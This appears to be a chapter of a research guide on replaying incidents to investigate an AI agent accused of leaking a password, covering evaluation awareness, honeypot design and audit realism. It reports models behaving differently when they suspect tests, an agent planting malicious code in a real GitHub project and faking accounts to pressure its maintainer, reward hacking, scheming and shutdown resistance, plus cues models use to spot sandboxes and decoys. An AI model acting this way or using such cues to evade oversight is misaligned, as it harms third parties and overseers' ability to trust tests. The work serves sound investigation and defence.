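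Surface features made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. For models of around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while recall and reasoning about purpose together rose to about 35%. A separate analysis of two Phi-3 models measured how much each word or symbol contributed to the answer. The most influential 5% of words and symbols accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one, which suggests that the larger model drew on more of the text.

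Singh and Chaudhary also tried to remove the cues. They took 200 prompts that the models confidently classed as tests and had another model rewrite them to remove suspicious features. On average, this changed the classification to real use in 48.2% of cases. Also changing the model's activations directly raised the figure to about 70%. Investigators generally cannot alter an accused agent's activations, because that changes the agent they are testing. Rewriting alone failed about half the time even with small models, so it is unlikely to be enough to make a replay convincing to a strong model.

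These results partly conflict with those of Nayan and colleagues, who found that models of similar size or larger mostly failed once format stopped being useful. This may be partly because Singh and Chaudhary analysed the reasons models gave, which may not have determined their answers. A model could react to a prompt's format and then give a thoughtful explanation about the prompt's purpose. The format-controlled experiment is stronger evidence here because it relies on whether answers were correct rather than on how models explained them.

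Neither study reveals much about the most capable agents. Singh and Chaudhary tested only models with fewer than about 14 billion parameters. The *EvalDetectBench* results suggest that newer commercial models are better at recognising tests, but do not isolate the effect of size. Strong models still use simple cues when these are available, as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's comparison. For a replay, it is safest to assume that a capable agent can use both kinds of cue.

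### The comparison with malware

Malware analysts have faced a similar problem for decades. They run suspicious programs in sandboxes, but some programs check for signs of a sandbox and stay harmless if they find any. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier rounds of this contest. Malware first looked for traces of virtual machines, and analysts hid those traces. It then measured small differences in timing, and analysts imitated real machines more closely or moved to real hardware. Next it looked for signs of normal use, such as browsing history and old files, and analysts began to add these artificially.

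Sui and colleagues think a fourth round is possible, in which malware looks for the traces that AI software leaves on a computer. They checked seven analysis sandboxes and three computers on which people had installed such software, and found twelve traces only on the three computers. They then tried to make a clean machine look similar by planting fake traces in five stages, from empty folders to installed packages and realistic data. The share of checks that found what they were looking for rose to about 40% at the third stage and then stopped rising. Simple tests of whether the traces were consistent with each other exposed four of five items as fake. The fifth was left over from a real installation.

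The researchers conclude that building a convincing environment takes much more effort than detecting a shallow imitation. Their measurements support this only roughly, because they measured the defender's effort in seconds of set-up and the attacker's in lines of code, which are not comparable, and both numbers were tiny at the three lowest stages. Their sample of three computers full of AI software also doesn't represent ordinary machines. But the underlying argument is convincing, because a checker needs only one inconsistency, while the defender has to keep a whole set of working software consistent and up to date. Investigators who rely on a tool simulator have the same problem.

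Aonzo and colleagues argue that an agent might plausibly evade an evaluation if it works over many steps, can examine its environment, and benefits from appearing safe, though they do not claim that agents are malware. The payments agent meets the first two conditions. It is much less clear whether its training or its owners' choices made appearing safe useful to it.

The comparison with malware also fails in ways that favour the investigators. The builders of a malware sandbox have to imitate a typical computer they have never seen, while the payments company can copy the server the agent worked on, including its real files, logs and signs of use. Many agents normally run in virtual machines, so being in one does not by itself suggest a replay. Malware loses little by doing nothing in a suspected sandbox, but an agent still has a task to finish and usually leaves a record of its reasoning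 and actions.

An agent's ability to recognize a replay is also harder to defeat than malware's ability to recognize a sandbox. Malware runs technical checks that its author wrote in advance, and an analyst who finds one in the code can often work out how to defeat it. An agent can respond to the meaning of what it reads, so a message that no engineer would write may alert it even if the machine is technically perfect, and the analyst has no single line of code to find and disable.

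The most important concern is a false accusation. If investigators assume that every harmless replay is a successful evasion, an innocent agent has no way to clear itself. When malware stays quiet in a sandbox, analysts may still find the harmful instructions in its code, but an agent has no such hidden program to inspect.

For the same reason, an investigator should be careful with Aonzo and colleagues' advice to run the same task in several versions of the environment and report the worst result. That is sensible when a company is deciding whether to release an agent, but an investigator who tries enough versions may eventually produce a leak that has nothing to do with the night in question. The payments company should run several versions, report all the results, and give the most weight to the versions that best match its records.

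## Whether suspicion of a test changes what the agent does

An agent can recognise a replay and still act exactly as it did the first time. A model may be able to detect tests in general, may have detected this test, and may have acted differently as a result. These are separate claims, and a replay misleads investigators only if the third is true. Most measurements of evaluation awareness concern the first two.

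Suppose the payments agent suspects a test in a share *q* of its replays. It leaks the password at rate *a* when it is suspicious and at rate *b* when it is not. Then

replay leak rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

If the agent suspected nothing on the night of the alarm, the company wants to know *b*, the agent's leak rate when it doesn't suspect a test. The leak rate in the replays differs from *b* by *q* × (*a* − *b*), where *q* is the share of replays the agent suspects and *a* is its leak rate in those replays. If *a* equals *b*, the error is zero even if the agent recognises every replay. If *b* is 30%, *a* is 5% and the agent suspects half the replays, it leaks in 17.5% of them, and ten replays have about an 85% chance of showing at least one leak. If it suspects all of them, that chance falls to about 40%. If *a* is larger than *b*, the replays make the agent look more dangerous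 than it is.

To find the effect of suspicion, researchers have to raise or lower it while keeping everything else the same. The company can't estimate *a* and *b* just by sorting its replays by whether the agent was suspicious and counting the leaks in each group, because an unusually exposed password might make the agent both more suspicious and more likely to take it.

### Suppressing suspicion inside the model

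Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025 for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report on a model's testing that its developer publishes with it). The researchers looked for features, meaning patterns in the model's activations, that had become much more prominent during alignment training. Many of these concerned fake, suspicious or fictional content. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more.

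We would expect this if suspicion had been holding the misbehaviour back. Hobbhahn agrees, but adds that questions about causation remain. One is whether the feature does anything else. To recognise a fraudulent request, a model probably needs some sense of what looks suspicious, so suppressing that sense might make it less careful even if it never thought about tests.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use a slightly different measure. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator that examines the model's internal activity in each audit transcript and a judge that scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the findings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for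 Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This score comes closer to measuring conduct than a count of how often a model mentions a test, but it does not show whether the choice became safer or more harmful, or what the model would have done without the suspicion. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. If that is right, the 43% cannot help an investigator decide whether a replay of Mythos 5.2 shows no misconduct only because the model suspected a test.

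### Editing the model's reasoning

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the model's written reasoning instead, as part of their work on training models not to scheme. When they removed reasoning about being evaluated from transcripts that contained it, covert behaviour (roughly, secretly breaking the rules) increased. It decreased when they inserted such reasoning, taken from another transcript, into transcripts that had none.

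The effect ran in both directions, which makes this stronger evidence than a correlation, but it was only partial. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may have been weighing several goals at once, or that removing the visible words may not have removed all of the suspicion. The inserted passages may also have reminded the model of its rules, not just of the test.

The payments company could run much the same experiment. If, at step 38 of a replay, the agent wrote that the outage looked like a drill, investigators could delete that remark and sample step 40 again. They would need to see and edit the model's full reasoning, which many providers do not allow.

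The same work reports that while OpenAI was training a model larger than o3, its reasoning model at the time, the share of responses that mentioned evaluation rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. This rise alone is not evidence that the model's conduct changed. If the model voiced all its suspicions, the rise could have lowered its measured rate of misbehaviour by only about a fifth, even if it behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test and exactly as before otherwise. Unspoken suspicion could make the effect much larger, which is why Hobbhahn asks how far we can trust the remaining 80% of results.

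Training against misbehaviour can also increase evaluation awareness. The anti-scheming training at least doubled it in o3, even though the researchers had removed examples that mentioned evaluation from the training material. If the payments company retrained its agent after the leak and used a replay to check the repair, a clean result could mean that the agent had become more careful with passwords or better at spotting replays.

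### When suspicion makes little difference

Nayan and colleagues told models outright what kind of situation they were in. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four other framings, and compared how often the models complied. Compliance changed by a statistically significant amount in 21 of the 140 comparisons, so the experiment found no reliable effect for most combinations of model and framing.

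On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. These results do not fit the idea that models behave well only when they think someone is watching. Perhaps any sign that the answer matters makes a model more careful.

Describing a request as hypothetical had the opposite effect in a few models, raising compliance by 30.1 percentage points in qwen2-7B. In a separate test of a small DeepSeek model on 2,587 pairs of prompts, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was described as hypothetical. But compliance barely rose, from 11.2% to 11.4%, and the model mostly gave ambiguous answers instead.

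These results come from fairly small models answering single requests, so they are a poor guide to how a capable agent behaves 40 steps into a task. They also depend on the grading method, since an AI judge found 21 significant changes where keyword counting found one. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that every model behaves better once it suspects a test.

### Agents that thought nothing was real

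Suspicion can also make an agent behave worse. In 2026, several agents attacked real systems after their developers or testers placed them in exercises.

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks before release, built one of these exercises. The model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach a production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented the company's name and did not notice that it matched a real, little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the name and the simulated company's internal addresses, but the environment also had working internet access. In a handful of runs, models went to the real domain instead, exploited vulnerabilities there, took credentials and got into a production database.

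Anthropic's models had good reason to think the real-world systems they compromised were part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prompt described the environment as simulated and without internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also mistook real systems for part of the test in the same exercise.

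Irregular concludes that the incident reveals nothing notable about the behaviour of any particular model, but it built the faulty exercise and so was not a neutral judge. In Anthropic's restarts, the model that had stopped on realising that its target was real usually carried on. This suggests that a mistaken belief can explain how an attack began without explaining why it continued.

Investigators can easily conclude too much from a replay of such an incident. If they rebuild Irregular's exercise in a sealed sandbox and the model attacks the target again, it is doing what the exercise asks, and this time its belief is correct. The replay shows how the accident could have happened, but not that the model would knowingly attack a real company.

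### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

It was harder to establish what the agents believed in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents there were trying to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately given them internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

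In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. A human reviewer rejected the change.

The institute wrote that it "cannot yet be certain when the agent understood it was taking real world action". In its technical report, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the institute is similarly unsure how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. The agent's recorded reasoning does not settle the question. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* cites a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. An agent can therefore hold different beliefs about the network, the website and the people on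 it, so asking whether it "knew it was a test" may be too crude.

In October, the institute published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the agent from just before it submitted the malicious code. The replays started from the summary that had replaced the agent's earlier context, and a tool simulator supplied the results of its actions for up to 50 turns. The summary had described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these with neutral wording, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

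The researchers restarted Mythos 5 with up to 16 pieces of added information, running 25 restarts at each of nine levels. They also asked separate copies directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. With about four pieces added, the model usually answered both questions correctly. But it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in every restart, even with all 16.

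When the researchers changed the evidence about what was real, the model's answers changed but its conduct did not. The model continued in 3 of 25 restarts when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", so an explicit prohibition usually worked where information about the victim had not. But the attack rate had started at 100%, so the experiment could not have detected an increase caused by the added information.

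Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their behavior, but its size depended on which question they were asked. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 often said yes and attacked anyway. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap almost disappeared for these three models but remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

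### Belief or excuse

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably using "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They listed 15 types of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the target was staged, though many human developers keep such a file. It also argued that a real exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise.

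All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The further it got into the task, the more likely it was to claim that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

In the model's defense, it was in an exercise, much of its environment really was simulated, and some of its mistakes look honest. In 12% of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic environment, an understandable mistake for a model whose training data ended earlier. Hobbhahn reports that other models are also often confused about the date, and that testers sometimes have to adapt a scenario to a model's false beliefs before it will accept the scenario as real. The study also relies on what models wrote, which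 may not reflect why they acted as they did.

An agent's remark that "this is only a simulation" gives an investigator only weak evidence about whether the environment looked simulated, or about whether the agent would have stopped if it had known the environment was real.

### Two kinds of suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness, where a model recognises that its surroundings are artificial, from knowing that someone is testing its alignment. A test may overstate the danger in the first case and understate it in the second.

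Both complicated the institute's larger experiment, in which it placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
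| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model nearly always worked out that its tools were not real. Its attacks still broke the rules of the challenge, but it might have been more careful on the real internet. Suspicion of a test does not explain Mythos 5's attacks well, because it attacked most often and rarely said that its tool results were fabricated.

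The newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, hardly ever attempted delivery, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. The institute therefore does not attribute the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in 2% of runs, but it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for.

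Anthropic and the other organisation disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's own replays also found large differences between models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of restarts from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But a difference in attack rates cannot settle the dispute, because it would be expected under either explanation. A more useful test would be to suppress the newer models' suspicion and count their attacks again.

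A model can also refrain from an attack for reasons unrelated to suspicion or good judgement. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, and the main reason it gave was practical obstacles. It might go ahead in a setting where the attack is easier.

### Establishing what the agent believed at the time

Investigators usually worry about what the agent believes during the replay. They also need to know what it believed during the original event, because the replay is a fair comparison only if the two beliefs roughly match.

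| Belief during the original event | Belief during the replay | How the replay can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The work is live | The work is live | Belief causes no mismatch |
| The work is live | This is a test | The agent holds back and looks innocent, or acts because nothing seems at stake and looks guilty |
| This is a test | This is a test | The act may recur, but this says little about what the agent would knowingly do to a real target |
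| This is a test | The work is live | The agent holds back, although it did act the first time |

Suppose the payments company runs regular emergency drills, and on the night of the alarm the agent mistook the outage for a drill. It sent the password to the outside host because it thought both were fake. If a replay convinces the agent that the emergency is real, the agent may not leak the password, and the company could wrongly conclude that the watchdog made up the leak.

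Investigators should look for the agent's belief in its reasoning from before step 40, since anything it wrote after the alarm may be an excuse. They can also restore the agent at step 39 and ask a separate copy, in several wordings, whether the host and the password are real. Given the Mythos 5 results, they should not rely on the answer alone but also change the evidence, for example by adding a line to the restored context saying that no drill is scheduled that night, and count how often the leak recurs. If the leaks stop, the mistaken belief probably mattered, but if they continue, something else probably led the agent to send the password.

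An agent that misbehaved because it genuinely mistook real work for a simulation would be less blameworthy, but not necessarily safe. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because models sometimes say this about real work. They cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal traffic. Suppose an agent leaks passwords only when it thinks it is in a simulation, and it thinks so in 90% of replays but only 0.76% of live sessions. The replays would overstate its leak rate almost 120 times, and taking that figure at face value would be very unfair to the agent. But in 100,000 live sessions, it would still mistake real work for a simulation about 760 times, and could leak a real password each time.

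## Planting the opportunity again: honeypots and their realism

On the night of the alarm, the payments agent had access to a working password for the live customer database, and the company can't safely give it one again. Most dangerous conduct raises the same problem, since investigators can't risk giving an accused agent a real production database to delete or a real company to break into. They have to plant a honeypot instead, which is a harmless opportunity to engage in the suspected behaviour, and record what the agent does.

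Security teams have long used honeypots against human intruders. They assume that nobody has a legitimate reason to access a fake server or use a fake password, so they treat any contact as suspicious. That assumption is much weaker in a replay, because the accused agent may have had legitimate work near the decoy. The payments agent was repairing a service on that server and may have had a good reason to open the password file, so accessing the decoy proves little by itself.

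### Building the decoy

The decoy has to pass for the original. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating fake credentials, real ones contain many details of the organisation that uses them. A fake key for Amazon's cloud service with a default region and a generic username has the right form, but a skilled attacker will recognise it. The payments company can keep the account name, length and format of the real password and change only the secret characters. It has to make the same substitution everywhere. If the agent read the real password at step 38, the restored context must show the decoy there, or the agent will find two passwords for one account. The company also needs to check any invented host or company name against the real internet, as Irregular's exercise showed.

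Where a decoy is placed can determine the result. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a small language model attacking a mock records service in a sealed laboratory. The service had decoys, including a backup file with a fake key, but a debugging page leaked the real key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and put a fake key on the debugging page. A second model used that key in 19 of 20 sessions. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and tasks, but an agent that already has what it needs has little reason to look elsewhere.

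Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, met the same problem when they planted five fake credentials around agents doing simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. None raised an alarm in the standard tests, because the agents worked through their tools and never opened the files containing the credentials. The payments company should therefore put its decoy in the same file as the original password, with the same permissions. If the agent never reaches that file in a replay, the company can't tell whether the agent would have left the decoy alone.

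The decoy also has to seem as valuable as the original. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers who earned a commission on loans, and a larger one if they improperly sent the customer to a private lender. The researchers added fake loan requests that promised large commissions. When fakes made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all the improper referrals. In the payments case, the password is valuable because it opens the customer database, so the copy of that database should hold a believable number of invented customers.

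Rassul and Rashid also added fake tools, one of them named "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server". They chose obviously malicious names so that an agent doing normal work would never call one. This makes sense for detecting an agent hijacked by an attacker's hidden instructions, but in a replay of an agent accused of its own misconduct, such a name would reveal that it was a test.

Finally, investigators should log each of the agent's actions with the decoy separately: opening the file, copying the password, trying it on the database, sending it out, or telling the engineer that it is exposed. In the one session of Ghifiardi's 20 without a hit, the model read the page with the fake key but presented a different key, which the service refused, so counting reads would have given a different total from counting uses. In the payments case, logging these actions separately also helps distinguish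 repair work from a leak. A file that signals when opened isn't enough, because *WiP* notes that it may send nothing if the reader is offline. The receiver that stands in for the outside host can keep its own log.

Ghifiardi's defence cut off any client that used the fake key. That is sensible on a live system, but in a replay it would change what the agent did afterwards. If the original transfer succeeded, the company should make the replayed one appear to succeed too.

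### Innocent agents that take the bait

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that uses decoy tools with names such as "admin_shell". It treats any call to one as a confirmed attack, with 100% precision, on the grounds that no harmless request leads there. Ghifiardi found a counterexample involving a decoy key. In a run with six agents, one had a legitimate job and the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched a debugging page, chose the fake key there over the correct one, and lost its access.

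This was one run with a small model, so we can't estimate a rate from it. Rassul and Rashid had no false alarms in 485 normal runs, all with GPT-4o-mini. For that model and those tasks, the true rate is therefore no more than about 0.8%. But those runs hardly tested decoy credentials, since the agents never opened the files. Innocent agents probably leave a sinister-looking tool alone but sometimes pick up a key that looks useful. A replay needs decoys that look useful, so its false-alarm rate is likely to be higher.

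### Surrounding the bait with real material

A convincing password will not help much if everything around it looks staged. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested how far real material can fix this. They used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits. An auditor model sets up a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor normally invents the system prompt, tool definitions and code, but the researchers gave it a library of real ones to copy or adapt. The default library on Petri's *Resources* page includes system prompts from commercial products such as ChatGPT and Cursor, and public codebases, some with bugs, impossible tests or security holes already planted.

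The audits tested for reward hacking, which means gaming the test instead of doing the task. In each of five scenarios, the user asked for a bug fix and told the model not to change the tests, but one test contained a condition that no correct fix could meet. This test was a honeypot because the easiest way to make it pass was to change it, which the user had forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and the model under test. The researchers ran ten audits per scenario, each with up to 60 turns. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5, allowed to reason at length, then compared every audit with 25 real transcripts of Kissane's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

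Real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% over the 50 audits. The system prompts and tool definitions also produced a substantial gain without the codebases. Realism was only slightly worse when the codebases were less relevant to the scenario, although the auditor more often ignored them and invented its own.

The researchers also looked at the judge's reasons for spotting the tests in a similar coding audit. With the real material, the judge cited a "too clean" transcript much less often, and strange user behaviour or artificial pressure less often. It cited tool results that contradicted each other slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. A payments company that runs copies of its real services avoids some of these contradictions.

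The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, cheated slightly more in them, but the error bars were wide. Perhaps suspicion has little influence on this kind of cheating. But the judge still identified the test in about two-thirds of the comparisons, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure of its situation. Fifty audits could also miss a modest effect. So if the payments company makes its sandbox more realistic and the leak rate stays the same, that is some evidence that the earlier faults were not restraining the agent. The agent might still behave differently in a sandbox more realistic than any the company tested.

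### When the event itself looks like a test

Real material helped much less in a more dramatic scenario. Kissane and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, which had often resisted shutdown in earlier tests. They gave it administrator rights and a series of small coding tasks. The model then received an alert that a script would shut it down and a new version would replace it. Its instructions required it to allow this, but it could edit the script.

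| Version of the shutdown scenario | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original scenario with real material | near 0% |
| Rewritten scenario | 15.0% |
| Rewritten scenario with real material | 19.3% |

The rewritten version placed the model partway through a long research project, with work of its own to lose, and added the alert to the end of an ordinary tool result. This helped more than all the real prompts, tools and code did. The percentages can't be compared directly with the 32.8% for reward hacking, because here the judge compared the audits with a mix of coding sessions and chats from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers chose chats that involved harmful requests or users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

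They then had the judge compare the real transcripts with each other. It rated the coding sessions most realistic and the harmful chats least realistic, although all were real. The bias was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, so models differ in what they rate as unrealistic. The payments company should therefore use the accused agent's own model as one of its judges.

A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, helps to separate the problems investigators can fix from those they can't. It describes audits for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in which the auditor was given a tool that wrote more natural messages. The win rate for the opening message alone rose from 23% to 47%, but complete audits looked no more realistic. The judge mainly cited the harmful subject and a story that developed too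 neatly. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely the story.

A prefix replay largely avoids the overly neat story that a simulation can introduce. But the harmful subject was part of the real event, so the replay may still look like a test however well the company copies the server. Kissane and colleagues could rewrite their scenario to make it more believable, but an investigator who makes the outage less severe or hides the password better may remove the trigger for the behavior under investigation.

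For the same reason, the target for a replay's realism win rate should be the original trajectory's own rate, not 50%. Suppose the company shows its judge the record of the real incident beside records of ordinary nights, and the judge picks the incident as the real one in only 10% of pairs. A replay that also scores 10% is about as believable as the incident it copies, while one that scores 50% has probably lost whatever made that night unusual. If the replay scores 1%, the company should look for faults in the sandbox.

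### How tempting the bait should be

If the bait is too weak, investigators will miss a real tendency. An agent that would have sent out a working password may ignore one that opens an empty database. Bait that is too strong can cause behavior that the original situation would not have caused. For example, even a careful agent may send the password if investigators print it in an error message and add a note that the outside host needs it urgently.

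*AutoHoney* planted honeypots in four production codebases to study scheming, where a model covertly pursues a goal its developers don't want. It used system prompts, planted documents and cues in the code to give the models goals that conflicted with their task. The presence of a goal, the severity of the threat to it and the scope of the task strongly predicted how often the models schemed. The content of the goal hardly mattered, and even promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming. An investigator who adds a goal to a replay may therefore get misconduct from an agent that had no such goal during the original incident.

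*AutoHoney* found that urgency had little effect, whereas removing pressure from the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt greatly reduced the harm. The payments company can't tell from these results how much the engineer's demand for speed mattered, so it should run replays with and without that demand. *AutoHoney* also adds to the mixed evidence on suspicion, since models that recognised a test usually schemed less but some took the bait anyway.

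*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often because they were overeager to play a role or reach a goal. Making the environments more realistic and removing nudges towards misconduct tended to bring the rate close to zero. The nudges may have created most of the misconduct, or the milder scenarios may have failed to bring out a tendency that some real situations would. Which explanation is right depends on whether real work contains similar nudges. Investigators of a particular incident can check the record for them. The engineer did ask the agent to hurry, so that request belongs in the replay, but a hint that nobody is watching belongs there only if the agent received one that night.

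Investigators can unintentionally strengthen bait by making repeated attempts. In the reward-hacking audits, the auditor was told to try different wordings if the model behaved well and to stop once it cheated. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it tests whether any wording makes the model cheat. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of misbehaving under each of ten wordings, it will misbehave at least once about 40% of the time. Investigators who want to know how the agent responds to the engineer's actual message should use that message every time and count every run.

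### Entrapment and matched controls

A defender of the accused agent could object that the investigators created the offence. This would resemble entrapment in criminal law, where officials induce someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. The objection is weak if the company only replaced a real password with a fake one in the same place, because the temptation was already there. It is much stronger if the investigators moved the password somewhere more convenient, removed a warning or made the engineer more insistent.

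Kissane and colleagues addressed a version of this objection in their scoring. Their judge did not count test-tampering as reward hacking if the user had permitted it, given ambiguous instructions, or demanded a pass by any means. It treated asking the user about a suspicious test as good behaviour. By this standard, the engineer's request for speed in the payments case would not by itself excuse a leak, since working quickly does not require sending a password to a stranger. But if the engineer had written "do whatever it takes", a harsh verdict on the agent would be much less fair. The replay also needs to offer the agent an honest alternative, so if it asks the engineer for help, something has to answer.

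Even with fair instructions, an agent may take the decoy because it is unusually tempting, rather than because of the conditions in the accusation. A matched control helps investigators tell which by keeping the same model, machine and decoy and removing only the feature that the accusation blames. Suppose the watchdog claims that the agent leaks passwords when the login service refuses it access. The company runs 20 replays with the recorded refusals and 20 in which the login works. In a prefix replay, it also has to change the restored history to match the working login.

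If the password leaks in 12 replays with refusals and none without, the result supports the accusation. If it leaks in 12 with refusals and 11 without, the refusals probably made little difference. The agent may leak passwords more generally than the watchdog claimed, or the decoy or the sandbox may be causing the leaks. The company can check its logs from ordinary nights, when the real password was in the same file. If the agent opened that file on hundreds of those nights and never sent the password anywhere, but sends the decoy in half of the control replays, the company should suspect the replay first.

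Ghifiardi's results show how a missing control can mislead. Each of three conditions had 20 sessions. The agent stole the records in all 20 when the debugging page leaked the real key, and in none when the page held a fake key or was removed. The protection therefore came from closing the leak, while the decoy identified the attacker. Without the sessions in which the page was removed, the fake key would have appeared to prevent the thefts. *SchemeArena* (2026) extends the idea of a control by building scenarios from separate factors, so that researchers can change one and keep the others fixed. Investigators can use the same design when an accusation blames several conditions at once.

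The company should also give the decoy to agents it has no reason to suspect. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such a check in its test of Anthropic's audit methods. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign models. Two benign models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The payments company can make a larger comparison by replaying past emergencies in which the agent had access to a password and did not leak it. If the agent sends out the decoy in a third of those replays too, doing so in a replay of the disputed night is weak evidence against the agent.

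### Decoys on live servers

The company could also plant honeypots outside the replay, by putting fake passwords on the several hundred servers where the same agent still works. The tasks, engineers and faults there would be real, so the agent would have no sandbox to notice. If it sent out a fake password during a real emergency, that would be better evidence of its tendencies than if it did the same in a simulated one.

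Decoys can also support a quick and limited response. In a single trial on a cloud server, Ghifiardi used an alert from a decoy login page to block the attacking client. The service refused that client's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the login attempt, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. Because innocent agents can also trigger decoys, Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the laboratory.

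Rassul and Rashid's system caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. But many of these detections came from a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts, which needs no deception. Across all runs with GPT-4o-mini, the list triggered 120 alarms and the fake tools triggered 15. For the payments company, a rule against sending data to unlisted hosts may therefore catch more leaks than a fake password.

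Agents may also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an attacking agent identified common open-source honeypots far more reliably when its prompt listed the clues to look for. This is another reason to build a decoy from the company's own files instead of using a standard package.

Testing a specific accusation with live decoys is slow, because an outage with a hurried engineer and an exposed password may happen only a few times a year. In the meantime, the suspected agent keeps working around real passwords. The company could reduce that risk by blocking transfers to unknown hosts while it waits, but a blocked transfer might change what the agent does next.

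## What a failed reproduction shows

Suppose the payments company restores its server, plants a decoy password and runs 20 prefix replays from just before step 40. Each time, the agent repairs the payment service and leaves the password alone. The company must then decide how much these results should lower its belief that the agent tends to leak credentials.

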